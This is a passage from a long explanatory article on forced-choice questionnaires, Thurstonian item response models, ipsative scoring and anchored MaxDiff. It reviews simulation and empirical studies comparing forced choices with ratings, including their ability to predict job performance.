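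The estimated level also depends heavily on the loadings, which are themselves estimates. In the two mirrored pairs, the tester might know *x* and *y* exactly but use loadings of 0.9 and 0.6 when the true loadings are 0.85 and 0.65. For Ana, *x* is then 0.2 and *y* is −0.2. The tester divides the difference of 0.4 by 0.3 and concludes that her two traits add up to 1.33, when they really add up to 2. An error of 0.05 in each loading has made the estimate of her level a third too low. The estimated difference between her traits is still correct, because the loadings add up to 1.5 either way.

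Finally, the scores depend partly on an assumption about the person made before they answer anything. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares multiply the probability of the person's choices by the population distribution, a normal curve centred on the average, and take the trait values at the peak of the result. This always produces a score, even from a short test, but it pulls scores towards the population average, more strongly when the choices contain less information.

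Suppose a test of two traits has only pairs with equal positive loadings. The choices give no information about the sum of the traits, so the model estimates the sum from the population distribution alone and gets zero for everyone. Ana and Ben would both get average scores on security and freedom. Eva would get a positive score on one and an equally large negative score on the other. These scores are ipsative again, although they come from a modern statistical model. Real tests fall somewhere between this case and a test in which opposite keying measures the level well. Scores from both kinds of test look alike, so a tester needs the standard errors, which show how uncertain each score is, to know how much of a person's estimated level came from their answers.

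### Strength inferred from inconsistency

A choice between two statements doesn't show how large the preference is. The model gets sizes from a series of choices, because people with a large preference are more consistent. If Ana chose between the same two statements many times with a fresh error each time, the proportions would translate into distances like this:

| Share of choices for security | Distance between the felt strengths |
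|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 69% | 0.5 |
| 84% | 1 |
| 98% | 2 |

Questionnaires rarely repeat a pair, so the model relies on choices between different statements about the same traits. It estimates a large difference between security and the other traits for someone who picks the security statement in nearly every block, and a small one for someone who switches back and forth.

These distances are measured in standard deviations of the errors. If a person's preference and their errors both doubled, the fraction inside Φ would stay the same and so would the choices. When a test consists only of pairs that compare several traits, the model cannot separate the errors of the two statements in a pair, so the researcher has to fix the uniquenesses at an arbitrary value.

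The inferred strength of a preference therefore depends on more than its actual strength. Thurstone describes a master's thesis in which different groups compared the same nationalities but answered different questions, such as which they would rather associate with and which they would rather have their sister marry. The proportions differed a good deal between questions, but the order of the nationalities stayed essentially the same. He thought the wording mostly affected how much the judgments varied. If so, changing the question would have changed the apparent distances between nationalities without necessarily changing how anyone felt about them.

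Carelessness has a similar effect. The uniquenesses in Thurstonian IRT belong to the statements and are the same for everyone, so the model has no parameter for how erratically a person answers. Suppose Eva, who would pick security 97% of the time in the first pair above, reads only half the questions and answers the rest at random. She would pick security about 73% of the time, and the distance between the felt strengths would appear a third of its true size. If she answered everything at random, she would look indifferent between security and freedom. In opposite-keyed pairs, random answers would make Ana look average overall.

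Someone with a slight but completely steady preference makes the same choices as someone with an overwhelming one. Someone torn between two things they care about passionately may waver as much as someone who cares about neither. Consistency is reasonable evidence of a strong preference when people answer with similar care and make errors of similar size, and testers can look for signs of careless answering. But Böckenholt (2006), in *Thurstonian-Based Analyses*, notes that behavioural research increasingly challenges the assumptions of choice models.

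### Asking how much better one statement fits

A tester can rely less on inconsistency by asking directly how strong a preference is. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2018), in *Ordinal Factor Analysis of Graded-Preference Questionnaire Data*, extended the model to graded pairs. The respondent compares one statement with the other and says whether it fits much more, slightly more, about the same, slightly less or much less.

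The underlying quantity is still the difference between two felt strengths, but four thresholds now divide it into five answers. If the thresholds were at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, a difference of 0.3 would produce "about the same", 0.8 "slightly more" and 2 "much more". The model also needs a second kind of error to allow for contradictory answers. In a ranking, a person who puts security above freedom and freedom above tradition has automatically put security above tradition. When the three pairs appear as separate questions, the same person may choose tradition over security.

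Brown and Maydeu-Olivares had 595 psychology students in Barcelona answer 60 graded pairs about five broad personality traits, made from 20 blocks of three statements. The students then rated the same 60 statements on a five-point scale. Reliabilities were between about 0.8 and 0.9 in both formats, and about 0.05 higher for the ratings. After correction for unreliability, the two sets of scores correlated almost perfectly on four traits and at 0.94 on agreeableness.

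With neuroticism reversed so that high scores were desirable on all five traits, the average correlation between traits was 0.20 for ratings and 0.14 for graded pairs. Ipsative scores on five scales would have averaged −0.25, so the model had removed the artefact that counting creates. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares suggest that the graded pairs also made people differentiate more between the statements. The setting was favourable, though, because the students had nothing to gain by misreporting and received a detailed personality report in return.

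Grading still reveals nothing about level when the two statements have equal positive loadings, and it brings back one weakness of ratings. The model applies the same thresholds to everyone, so a person who tends to say "much more" will seem to have stronger preferences than a person who feels the same but says "slightly more".

### Finding the zero point with additional questions

To find the point at which a person is indifferent, researchers have to ask for something that ordinary comparisons leave out.

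Thurstone proposed comparing combinations. In the 1952 talk, he describes an ongoing experiment in which several hundred people chose between birthday presents. Besides comparing single presents, they said whether they would rather have two presents together or a third alone. Thurstone and Lyle Jones published a study of this kind in 1957.

To see why combinations help, suppose the single comparisons give A a value of 1, B a value of 2 and C a value of 5, measured from an arbitrary starting point. The true values are 1 + *z*, 2 + *z* and 5 + *z*, where *z* is unknown. Adding *z* to each present does not affect comparisons between single presents, but a combination contains it twice. If people are indifferent between A and B together and C alone, then

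(1 + *z*) + (2 + *z*) = 5 + *z*

and *z* is 2. The true values are 3, 4 and 7, so all three presents are welcome.

The method assumes that the value of a combination is the sum of the values of its parts. Thurstone expected this to hold well enough for a handful of different objects. It would fail for two umbrellas, since the second adds little, or for a camera and its film, which are worth more together. The assumption is harder still to apply to values like Schwartz's. A person can say whether they would take two presents over a third, but it is less clear what having security and tradition together instead of freedom would mean, or whether the importance of the first two adds up.

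*Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* describes three methods that may locate the zero point, and applies the approach to judgments of values. The methods use nested models, in which one model is a special case of another. The researcher fits both and checks whether the more general one accounts for the answers better.

Market researchers have a simpler method. They often use most-and-least questions, which they call MaxDiff or best-worst scaling, and their clients want to know whether customers care about any of the features listed. Jordan Louviere, who invented MaxDiff, added a question after each block of features, asking whether all, some or none of them are important. The analysis then treats the boundary between important and unimportant as an extra item with a value of zero. If the person answers "all", every feature in the block ranks above the boundary. If they answer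 "some", the boundary lies between the best and the worst.

Orme (2009), in *Anchored Scaling in MaxDiff Using Dual Response*, tested this on features of drive-through restaurants. Orme works for Sawtooth Software, which sells software for such surveys. A first group of respondents compared 24 features. New respondents then saw either the 12 that had scored highest or the 12 that had scored lowest. None of them compared features across the two lists, so their choices alone could not show which list was better. With the additional question, all 12 of the stronger features scored above all 12 of the weaker ones, and the new scores explained about 95% of the variation in the original ones. Respondents took about three seconds to answer the question each time.

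Anchoring the choices with ratings worked less well. *Using Calibration Questions to Obtain Absolute Scaling in MaxDiff* (Orme, 2009) used the same design with 30 political priorities and respondents who leaned towards the US Democratic Party. After the choices, respondents rated some of the priorities from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". Those who had seen only the less popular half rated their favourite 3.99 out of 5 on average, almost the same as the 3.98 from those who had seen only the more popular half. People had evidently adjusted their ratings to the list they saw.

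Orme got better results by asking people to name their own best and worst priorities and then compare them with the ones on the list. Respondents who saw the less popular half of the list preferred their own best idea to the list's winner 70% of the time, compared with 25% for those who saw the more popular half. Anchoring on these comparisons explained 91% of the variation in the original scores, while the plain ratings explained 70%.

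Both experiments recovered group averages, which is easier than locating one person's zero point. Orme deliberately calls the drive-through scores "anchored" instead of "absolute". One person may call a feature important when another who cares just as much would not, and people from different cultures may use the word differently. The anchor therefore reintroduces differences in word use that forced choice was supposed to avoid, but only at one boundary. Respondents who saw the weaker features also answered less consistently, which squeezed those features' scores together.

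A price gives the boundary a clearer meaning. Schramm and Lichters (2024), in *Incentive alignment in anchored MaxDiff yields superior predictive validity*, had 448 people in Germany choose between video games with prices attached. Some said after each block whether they would buy all, some or none of the games. Others answered a separate question about each game at the end. The choices were hypothetical for half of the participants. The other half knew they had a 1-in-40 chance of receiving a game, determined by one of their answers, plus whatever was left of €55 after its price.

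Everyone then made further choices that could have the same real consequences and included the option of buying nothing. Scores from participants who had faced real stakes throughout correctly predicted about 65% of these choices, compared with about 48% for the hypothetical groups. The type of anchor made no significant difference. People in the hypothetical groups also overstated how much they would buy, so their apparent zero point was too low.

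The option to buy nothing provides a real point of indifference, the price above which a game is no longer worth buying for that person. Comparing these points between people still requires care, because €50 is a larger sacrifice for some than for others. A survey of values cannot offer security or tradition at a stated price, so its closest equivalents are hypothetical sacrifices and questions about importance.

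## Simulations in which the true scores are known

In a real test, nobody knows how conscientious the respondents are, so a tester can only compare their scores with other imperfect measurements. In a simulation, a computer gives each invented person a set of traits and each statement a threshold and loadings, then works out which statements each person would choose if they followed the Thurstonian IRT model. A second program estimates the traits from the choices alone, and the researcher compares these estimates with the true values.

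In these simulations, reliability is the squared correlation between the true and the estimated scores, and researchers usually treat 0.80 as acceptable. They also report the typical error in standard deviations of the trait. On this scale, giving everyone the average score would produce an error of 1.

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares ran the first simulations of this kind when they introduced the model in 2011. They varied the length of the test, the size of the blocks and the correlations between traits. The model recovered the traits well when about half of the comparisons paired a positively keyed statement with a negatively keyed one. With this mix, a test of five traits with 20 blocks of three statements had a reliability of 0.86. When all statements were positively keyed, the model did poorly with few traits, but Brown and Maydeu-Olivares thought it could do well with many traits that were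 not strongly correlated.

### Five traits

Bürkner and colleagues tested this more thoroughly. They simulated 2,000 people ranking statements about three to five traits in blocks of three, and repeated each combination of conditions 100 times. The table shows results for five traits and high loadings (0.65 to 0.95). In same-keyed blocks, all the statements point in the same direction.

| True correlation between traits | Blocks per trait | Reliability, same-keyed | Reliability, mixed-keyed | Limit for ipsative scores |
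|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 27 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 27 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.56 |

The last column gives the squared correlations from Clemans's formula. These are the reliabilities that scores would have if they captured each person's profile perfectly but contained no information about the level.

With traits correlated at 0.3, the 15-block same-keyed test (nine blocks per trait) only just reached this limit. The 45-block one (27 per trait) went well past it, so its choices must have contained some information about level. This supports Brown's argument that unequal loadings can reveal the level, but each block adds little information. Even with 45 blocks, the same-keyed test did much worse than the mixed test with 15.

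The estimated correlations between traits have the same weakness. In the shorter same-keyed test, the estimates for five unrelated traits averaged −0.22, close to the −0.25 that counting produces. When the true correlations were 0.3, the estimates were about −0.14. Mixed-keyed blocks produced almost no bias in these estimates.

Same-keyed blocks did somewhat better when the traits correlated as five broad personality traits do in a widely used questionnaire, with a reliability of 0.77 in the shorter test. One of these traits is neuroticism, which correlates negatively with most of the others. But a same-keyed block that includes neuroticism can pair "I worry a lot" with "I pay attention to details", and an applicant will easily see which one to choose. Scoring the trait as emotional stability instead would make the same block mixed-keyed, with no change to its wording. Bürkner later warned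 that negative correlations help only if a high score is desirable on every trait.

The model also tended to underestimate high scores and overestimate low ones. Its standard errors were larger for people far from the average, who are often the ones an employer most wants to identify.

### Thirty traits

Bürkner and colleagues also simulated 1,000 people taking a test of 30 traits with 90 blocks of three, similar in structure to the Occupational Personality Questionnaire. The loadings were again high.

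| True correlations between traits | Reliability, same-keyed | Reliability, mixed-keyed | Limit for ipsative scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| All 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| As in the Occupational Personality Questionnaire | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |

They concluded that a test with this many traits could produce accurate, non-ipsative scores even from same-keyed blocks. The same-keyed test did badly only when all 30 traits correlated at 0.3, which they thought unrealistic. Each result came from a single run, because the calculations took days.

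A year later, the same three researchers reached a less optimistic conclusion in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, which compared 384 conditions with between 5 and 30 traits. Some conditions used the high loadings from before, and others used loadings that averaged 0.5, the average they had found in a real 30-trait questionnaire. Same-keyed blocks reached a reliability of 0.80 with ten traits when loadings were high, but stayed below 0.80 even with 30 traits when loadings were realistic.

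The typical error in the best realistic same-keyed condition was 0.46. For a person with an average score, the 95% interval therefore extended 0.90 standard deviations on either side of the average, a range that contains 63% of the population. Counted scores had a typical error of 0.67 in the same condition.

Test designers can raise the loadings by making the statements about a trait more alike, but the test then covers less of the trait.

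The researchers also compared each person's average estimated score across all the traits with their true average, a check that the earlier study lacked. In same-keyed tests the correlation never exceeded 0.85, even with 30 traits and high loadings, and it was low when the traits were unrelated. They concluded that the scores were still partly ipsative.

This is compatible with the high reliabilities for single traits. When 30 traits are unrelated, most people's true averages are close to zero, so scores can contain no information about those averages and still have a reliability of up to 0.97. The earlier result for unrelated traits therefore shows that a test can measure each trait well without revealing much about a person's overall level.

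The information the model did have about level came mainly from correlations between traits, and much less from differences in loadings. Suppose that people who value security more also tend to value conformity and tradition more, while stimulation is unrelated to all three. Someone who always ranks those three above stimulation probably values them more than most people do, so the model gives that person high scores on all three.

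But the person may care about the three values exactly as much as the average person and simply dislike excitement. If the three values were perfectly correlated and the choices revealed only differences, the model would split the gap between the three values and stimulation. A person who was average on the three and two standard deviations below average on stimulation would score one standard deviation above average on the three and one below on stimulation. This is the best guess across the population, but it gets this person's level wrong.

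Such guesses can be quite accurate when a test measures many related traits. Bürkner calculates that in the questionnaire with 30 traits, 29 of them together explain, on average, 81% of the variation in the remaining one. For the five broad traits in the same questionnaire, four explain only 23% of the variation in the fifth.

### Sums, differences and other formats

In these studies, the program had to estimate the loadings and the people's traits from the same choices, so inaccurate loadings might have caused some of the errors in people's scores. Frick, Brown and Wetzel (2021) ruled this out in *Investigating the Normativity of Trait Estimates From Multidimensional Forced-Choice Data* by giving the program the true loadings, thresholds and correlations between traits. They simulated 162 conditions with 5 or 15 traits, blocks of two to four statements, and loadings between 0.65 and 0.95.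 Each condition had 1,000 people and 1,000 runs.

They then measured how far the estimates were from the true scores for the sum of two traits, which reflects a person's level, and for the difference between them, which reflects the person's profile.

| | Average error, same-keyed | Average error, mixed-keyed |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of two traits | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Difference between two traits | 0.39 | 0.39 to 0.40 |

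Same-keyed blocks measured the profile as well as mixed blocks did, but they measured the level much worse, even though the program was given the exact loadings. To illustrate why, Frick and colleagues compared two people with the same profile and different levels. In 60 same-keyed pairs, the two people's probabilities of choosing a given statement always differed by less than 0.10. The loadings were unequal enough to meet Brown's condition for recovering the level, but too similar to measure it well.

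Keying was by far the most important design choice, accounting for 43% to 47% of the variation in accuracy. Block size accounted for about 3% when the number of comparisons was held constant, and it made almost no difference whether all traits had the same number of statements.

The same invented people also answered the statements in other formats. Averaged over all conditions, the errors for a single trait were:

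| Format | Average error |
|---|---|
| Five-point rating | 0.17 |
| True or false | 0.26 |
| Forced choice, scored with the model | 0.32 |
| Forced choice, scored by counting | 0.39 |

The order largely reflects how much information the answers contain. A five-point rating places a person relative to four thresholds, so ratings of three statements contain 12 yes-or-no results. Three true-or-false answers contain only three. A ranking of three statements also contains three, one for each pair of statements. With mixed-keyed blocks, the model's scores were almost as precise as those from true-or-false questions.

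The ratings had an important advantage, though, because all the invented people used the five-point scale in the same way. The error of 0.17 is therefore what ratings can achieve when people have none of the habits that forced choice is meant to prevent.

Frick and colleagues also found that the model's reliability estimates were too high. The error was largest in same-keyed tests and grew with block size, because the model treats the comparisons within a block as independent when they are not. A tester who relies on the reported standard errors will be too confident about people's scores, especially in tests that measure level badly.

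### Better pairs and finer answers

If same-keyed blocks reveal so little about level, a test designer can try to choose better pairs or ask for more detailed answers. Bürkner worked out what each change could achieve. In an ideal case, the respondent would report the exact difference between the felt strengths of two statements. The information in that answer is then

about the average of the two traits: (*λ*ᵢ − *λ*ₖ)² / (2 − *λ*ᵢ² − *λ*ₖ²)

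about the difference between them: (*λ*ᵢ + *λ*ₖ)² / (4(2 − *λ*ᵢ² − *λ*ₖ²))

Information adds up across questions, so twice as much is worth twice as many questions of the same kind. For three pairs of statements about security and freedom discussed earlier, the formulas give:

| Loadings | Information about the average | Information about the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
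| 0.8 and −0.8 | 3.56 | 0 |

By this measure, about 33 pairs with loadings of 0.9 and 0.6 provide as much information about level as one mixed-keyed pair. Bürkner proves that, in a balanced test, the best design makes exactly half of the pairs mixed-keyed and uses the highest loadings available. In an example with five traits and 20 pairs, the typical standard error was 0.37 for the best mixed design and 0.73 for the best same-keyed design.

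Under assumptions that Bürkner considers reasonable, a choice between two options keeps about 13% of the information in the exact difference. A graded answer keeps about 65% with five options and about 85% with ten.

But grading can only preserve information that a pair would provide in the first place. With few traits and similar loadings, people who were high or low on everything still got scores too close to the average, even when their answers were infinitely fine. For a reliability above 0.80 from same-keyed pairs, Bürkner suggests the following combination as a rough guide:

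- 90 graded pairs with five options
- ten traits, some of them negatively correlated
- loadings that average 0.8 and differ by 0.2 within each pair

These loadings are far above the average of 0.5 in the real questionnaire. Bürkner also suspects that the more the loadings in a pair differ, the harder it is to make the two statements equally attractive.

Lingel, Bürkner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Personality When Stakes Are High*, simulated graded pairs in 960 conditions and also had an algorithm choose which statements to pair. Reliability was good and the scores were only slightly ipsative when half the pairs were mixed-keyed. With 20% mixed-keyed pairs, reliability was lower and the scores showed signs of ipsativity, so adding a few negative statements to a test is not enough to avoid these problems.

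Same-keyed pairs also worked well if the algorithm had optimized the combination of loadings. This is promising for hiring, because such a test needs no statements that obviously make an applicant look bad. However, in the study with 384 conditions, trying to make the loadings within each block as different as possible brought no improvement in the conditions checked. That study used rankings of three statements instead of graded pairs, which may explain the difference. An algorithm that relies on differences between loadings also needs accurate estimates of the loadings.

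Simulations of graded pairs leave out some habits of real people. *Moving Beyond Likert and Traditional Forced-Choice Scales* (2024) found that graded pairs with four or five options were about as reliable as ratings with the same number. With four options, people had a moderate tendency to choose the extremes, and with five they had weak tendencies towards both the extremes and the middle. Simulations with honest respondents also can't show whether graded pairs resist faking, which Schulte, Kaup and colleagues (2024) studied with 573 people.

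### Adding a few rating questions

Another way to measure the level is to ask about it directly in part of the test. Some older workplace tests already combined ratings with forced choices. In the Inventory of Management Competencies, for example, people rate every statement and also pick the most and least accurate one in each set of four. The test then adds the two kinds of score together.

Xiao, Liu and Li (2017), in *Integration of the Forced-Choice Questionnaire and the Likert Scale*, simulated a version in which different statements serve as ratings and as choices. One model estimates the traits from all the answers together. The traits correlated at 0.2, and the tests had ten questions per trait. Without any mixed-keyed pairs, the reliabilities were:

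| Share of questions that are ratings | Two traits | Five traits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 60% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the two-trait test, 20% is only four ratings, two for each trait. They helped so much because same-keyed pairs about only two traits all measure the same contrast between them. A few ratings show roughly where the person stands, and the choices then help to separate the traits. With five traits, the choices alone gave more accurate scores, so the ratings improved them less.

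Using mixed-keyed pairs instead of ratings for 20% of the questions raised the reliability for two traits to 0.56. Using both mixed-keyed pairs and ratings raised it to 0.75. Ratings also made the calculations more stable, because the model sometimes failed to reach a solution when a short test of two traits contained only choices.

However, the estimated level now depends heavily on a few ratings. An applicant who exaggerates on four questions can raise their scores even if all their choices are honest. If Ben gives low numbers out of habit, the model will lower its estimate of how much he cares. Xiao and colleagues recommend using statements with little social desirability for the ratings. Such statements are hard to find for a trait that employers want, such as conscientiousness.

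### How invented respondents differ from real ones

All these simulations assume that people answer honestly and choose as the model predicts. In the simulations of Thurstonian IRT, each statement measures one trait, the random errors follow a normal distribution, and everyone answers with the same care. The program that estimates the traits uses the same kind of model that generated the answers. Frick and colleagues therefore describe their results as the maximum precision that tests could achieve if answers were not distorted.

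The assumption of honesty matters most for mixed-keyed blocks. Bürkner and colleagues argue that applicants will usually see that the negatively keyed statement looks worse. If they all reject it for that reason, their choices give no information about their traits. This design measures trait levels best, but it may fail when people have the most reason to misreport. A test with a reliability of 0.90 in a simulation could do much worse in hiring.

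This problem may be smaller for values. Many people would see nothing wrong with caring little about their family's customs, so a statement expressing that attitude could be about as attractive as one in favour of freedom. A test designer would still have to check this with the intended test-takers, since it depends on what they and their community admire.

Real people may also find the comparisons difficult. Bürkner and colleagues cite a think-aloud study by Sass and others in which people reported comparing the statements in a block two at a time, but only 76% said they had no difficulty keeping all three in mind. According to Frick and colleagues, participants sometimes judged the statements separately, without comparing them. The model would treat such a choice as a careful comparison.

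Even a perfect simulation of this kind wouldn't show whether choices can reveal a zero point, because none of the invented people has a point at which they are indifferent to security.

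## The same people measured both ways

Researchers usually check real people's forced-choice results against ratings by the same people. Chawota and colleagues pooled 49 independent samples of people who had taken matching personality tests in both formats. To measure ipsativity, they compared the correlations between traits in the two formats. If forced choices hide differences in level, these correlations should be lower in the forced-choice scores than in the ratings.

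They were meaningfully lower, by an amount that varied considerably between tests. Scores from counting choices were more ipsative than scores from item response models. Tests with equally desirable statements in each block were also more likely to be ipsative, and the models fully removed the problem only if some blocks contained statements that differed in desirability.

Keying probably explains much of this. A designer who matches statements carefully will end up with mostly same-keyed blocks, and in the simulations those blocks revealed little about level.

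Tests that were more ipsative also had lower construct validity, meaning that their scores fitted less well with what psychologists expect of the traits. Their average scores rose less when people faked, but this is partly because the average across all traits cannot change in a fully ipsative test. A small rise in average scores therefore doesn't prove that people answered honestly.

This way of measuring ipsativity treats the ratings as correct, which they may not be. Traits can also correlate in ratings because some people rate every flattering statement highly. Forced choice prevents this, so some of the gap between the formats may come from an error in the ratings that forced choice removes. Unbalanced blocks may raise the correlations either because they reveal people's levels or because some people always pick the better-looking statement.

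### What a correlation of 0.7 leaves open

In their 2012 article on ipsative data, Brown and Maydeu-Olivares analysed how 610 people answered the Customer Contact Styles Questionnaire, a test for sales and customer service jobs. It measures 16 traits with 32 blocks of four positively keyed statements. In each block, people rated every statement from 1 to 5, then picked the one most like them and the one least like them. Of these people, 355 took the test in return for feedback and 255 were applying for jobs.

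| | Ratings, added up | Choices, counted | Choices, scored with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between traits | 0.22 | −0.07 | 0.12 |
| Standard deviation of people's average score across all traits | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Median correlation with the ratings of the same trait | – | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Median reliability | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

(The 0.70 is a correlation with ratings that Brown and Maydeu-Olivares had also scored with a statistical model. That hardly changed the ratings: the two versions correlated at 0.98.)

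The first two rows are closely connected, since people's averages across the 16 traits vary more when the traits are positively correlated. Counting removed nearly all the differences between people in these averages. Thurstonian IRT closed about two-thirds of the gap in the average correlation, a good result for a test with no negatively keyed statements.

The third row hardly changes, however. The counted scores agreed with the ratings almost as well as the model's scores did, even though they contained next to no information about level. By Clemans's formula, subtracting each person's average from the ratings would give scores that still correlated at about 0.86 with the originals. Two formats can therefore correlate at 0.7 or 0.8 even when all information about level is lost. The same caution applies to the high agreement that Otero, Cuadrado and Martínez (2020) found between ratings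 and a partially ipsative test of five broad traits.

Comparing whole profiles is a better check, because the distance between two profiles also depends on how high each one is. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares calculated this distance for every person, allowing for the correlations between traits. The median distance from the rating profile was 3.91 when the choices were scored by counting and 3.02 when they were scored with the models. One person had mostly below-average ratings, but counting put most of that person's scores above average to offset a few very low ones. The model's profile for that person was similar to the rating profile.

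The model's scores also produced the same four groups of traits as the ratings: conscientiousness, dominance, agreeableness, and adaptability and dynamism. The counted scores instead produced contrasts, such as drive versus agreeableness.

Some of the disagreement between the formats is measurement error. With the reliabilities in this study, two measures of the same trait would correlate at about 0.82, so 0.70 is closer to full agreement than it looks. But people chose between statements they had rated moments earlier, and some probably tried to make their choices match their ratings. The agreement might have been lower if they had answered the two parts on different days.

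### Choices against true-or-false answers

Frick and colleagues had 999 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada respond to the same 60 statements about five broad personality traits twice, at least two weeks apart. One time, participants ranked the statements in 20 blocks of three, matched for desirability. The other time, they marked each statement true or false. With blocks of three, neither format provided more information than the other.

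Frick and colleagues expected forced-choice answers to be more valid, because weighing statements against each other might make people think harder about how their traits differ. People can answer a true-or-false question quickly from a general impression.

The correlations between the two formats ranged from 0.70 for conscientiousness to 0.93 for neuroticism. These estimates are for the underlying traits and exclude random error in the answers, so the two formats measured somewhat different things as conscientiousness.

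The same people responded to the same statements in both formats, but the correlations between their traits differed. In the true-or-false answers, neuroticism and conscientiousness correlated at −0.35, so more neurotic people tended to be less conscientious. In the forced-choice answers, the correlation was +0.28, which would lead a researcher to the opposite conclusion.

Frick and colleagues found no sign of ipsativity overall, because the average correlation between the traits was 0.07 in the choices and 0.00 in the true-or-false answers. That average is weak evidence, though, because it depends on the direction in which neuroticism is scored. If we reverse it to measure emotional stability, its correlation with conscientiousness falls from 0.35 in the true-or-false answers to −0.28 in the choices, as we would expect if level had been lost. Reversing it also leaves only 8 of the 60 pairs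 mixed-keyed. Some of the level may therefore have been lost.

The researchers then tested how well each format predicted other facts about the participants, such as their number of Facebook friends, their body mass index and whether they supervised anyone at work. The two formats did almost equally well. The correlations were small in both, and the largest was 0.33, between extraversion and number of Facebook friends.

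The forced-choice answers did worse when the other measures were questionnaires about depression, life satisfaction and quality of life. Agreeableness correlated with depression at −0.41 in the true-or-false answers but only −0.08 in the forced-choice answers. Its correlations with quality of life were 0.42 and 0.11.

### Ratings as the yardstick

The questionnaires on well-being used rating scales, which may have favoured the true-or-false format. Someone who likes to give a good impression can mark every kind statement as true and then report an excellent quality of life. This makes agreeableness and quality of life correlate even if kind people are no happier than others. The habit has much less effect on a person's choices between equally attractive statements, so those choices correlate less with the questionnaires. Psychologists call this shared method bias.

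A format that hides a person's overall level across traits could produce the same result. If happier people really are somewhat more agreeable, conscientious and outgoing than unhappy people, such a format will hide part of the real connection between these traits and happiness.

The results for Facebook friends and body mass index favour the first explanation, because the habits that affect ratings have less effect on facts like these. If the choices had lost a lot of real information, they should have predicted such facts less well too. But with correlations this small, a moderate loss would have been hard to detect. Frick and colleagues also looked for outcomes that depend on differences between traits, such as high conscientiousness combined with low neuroticism, and choices measure such differences well. They left out the 12% of correlations that were close to zero or went against their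 predictions.

Another way to look for shared method bias is to change the format of the measures used for comparison. Wetzel and Frick (2020), in *Comparing the validity of trait estimates from the multidimensional forced-choice format*, compared choices and ratings using scoring meant to make people comparable in both. According to Frick and colleagues, the choices agreed less well than the ratings with other measures that were also ratings. When each format was compared with other measures in its own format, the choices agreed better. Part of the ratings' apparent advantage therefore came from comparing them with more ratings. But two forced-choice tests can also share errors. If both lose people's levels, they may still agree closely about everyone's profile.

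Agreement between different people is harder to explain by one person's habits. Managers often rate an employee highly on everything because they admire one quality, an error called the halo effect. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares cite a 2007 study by Bartram in which managers assessed employees' behaviour at work. The managers' choices between statements correlated up to 50% more strongly with related personality traits than their ratings did. Frick and colleagues cite a later study of workplace appraisals in which forced choice consistently improved agreement between how people described themselves and how others described them.

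In such appraisals, much of the difference in people's average ratings comes from the halo effect, so a format that plays down those averages can be more accurate. This doesn't hold when people describe themselves honestly and some of them really are higher on most traits. Which format is more accurate depends on how much of the variation in average ratings is real, and comparing the two formats isn't enough to determine that.

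*Moving Beyond Likert and Traditional Forced-Choice Scales* judged the formats by whether the statements grouped into the traits the test was meant to measure. Forced choice did better on this than ratings with the same number of answer options, and was less affected by habits such as favouring extreme answers. But plain choices between two statements were less reliable than ratings with two options.

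### Predicting job performance

Employers can check test scores against job performance. If a statistical model recovers real information that counting loses, its scores should predict performance at least as well as simple counts do. Fisher, Robie and colleagues (2019), in *Criterion-related Validity of Forced-Choice Personality Measures*, expected the model's scores to predict better but found that they predicted worse.

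The researchers studied 613 employees in 11 marketing and sales groups. The employees had little reason to distort their answers, because they already had their jobs and took the test for research. The commercial test had 20 blocks of three statements and covered ten traits. The statements in each block were matched for attractiveness and all keyed in the same direction. The researchers estimated the model's loadings from a separate sample of 12,018 people. Experts chose the relevant traits for each job, and the researchers combined the scores on those traits into a single score.

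| | Choices, counted | Choices, scored with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with job performance | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| After correction | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| 95% confidence interval after correction | 0.29 to 0.48 | −0.15 to 0.15 |

The correction allows for unreliable measures of performance and for the limited range of personalities among people who already have the job. Counting did better in 10 of the 11 groups.

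The combined scores measure slightly different things under the two methods. Because counted points have a fixed total, the counted score shows how strongly a person prefers statements about the relevant traits to statements about the others. The model also estimates how high the person is on all the traits overall, but a test like this provides little information about that. If that estimate is mostly noise, or if the overall level has little to do with selling, it will dilute the useful part of the score.

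A related explanation from Fisher and colleagues is that overlapping traits add less new information when a tester combines them. The traits chosen for a job correlated with each other at 0.15 to 0.48 on average in the model's scores, but slightly negatively in the counted scores. This can't be the whole explanation, because single traits also usually predicted performance less well when scored with the model. The three exceptions were the smallest groups, with 15 to 22 people each.

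They also suggest that the model may not suit a test designed to be scored by counting, particularly one with only same-keyed blocks. But they cite a 2018 study by Lee, Lee and Stark in which 417 university students took a test with mixed-keyed blocks, and the model's scores again predicted outcomes outside work no better than counted scores did.

The evidence in the model's favour comes from 219 call centre operators who took the Customer Contact Styles Questionnaire. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares compared their scores with the bonuses they earned. Every trait in the test should help in such a job, but with counted scores, flexible and persuasive operators appeared to earn less, with correlations of −0.21 and −0.14. With the model, all five significant correlations were positive and involved plausible traits, such as being analytical and attentive to detail. Fisher and colleagues put the model's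 average advantage in that study at 0.09. The questionnaire was also entirely same-keyed, so keying can't explain why the two studies disagree. However, it was about twice as long and measured 16 traits instead of ten, so the model had more information to use.

An employer therefore can't assume that using a statistical model to remove artefacts from the scores will improve predictions. Counted scores could also predict well without measuring people's trait levels, because success in a job may depend mostly on which of a person's traits stand out from the rest.

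### How people arrive at a choice

Sass, Frick and colleagues (2020), in *Taking the Test Taker's Perspective*, asked people to think aloud while they answered forced-choice questions. People went through a process similar to answering a rating question, with the added step of weighing the statements in a block against each other. This may be one reason the formats agree as well as they do, because people often begin choosing by judging how well each statement fits.

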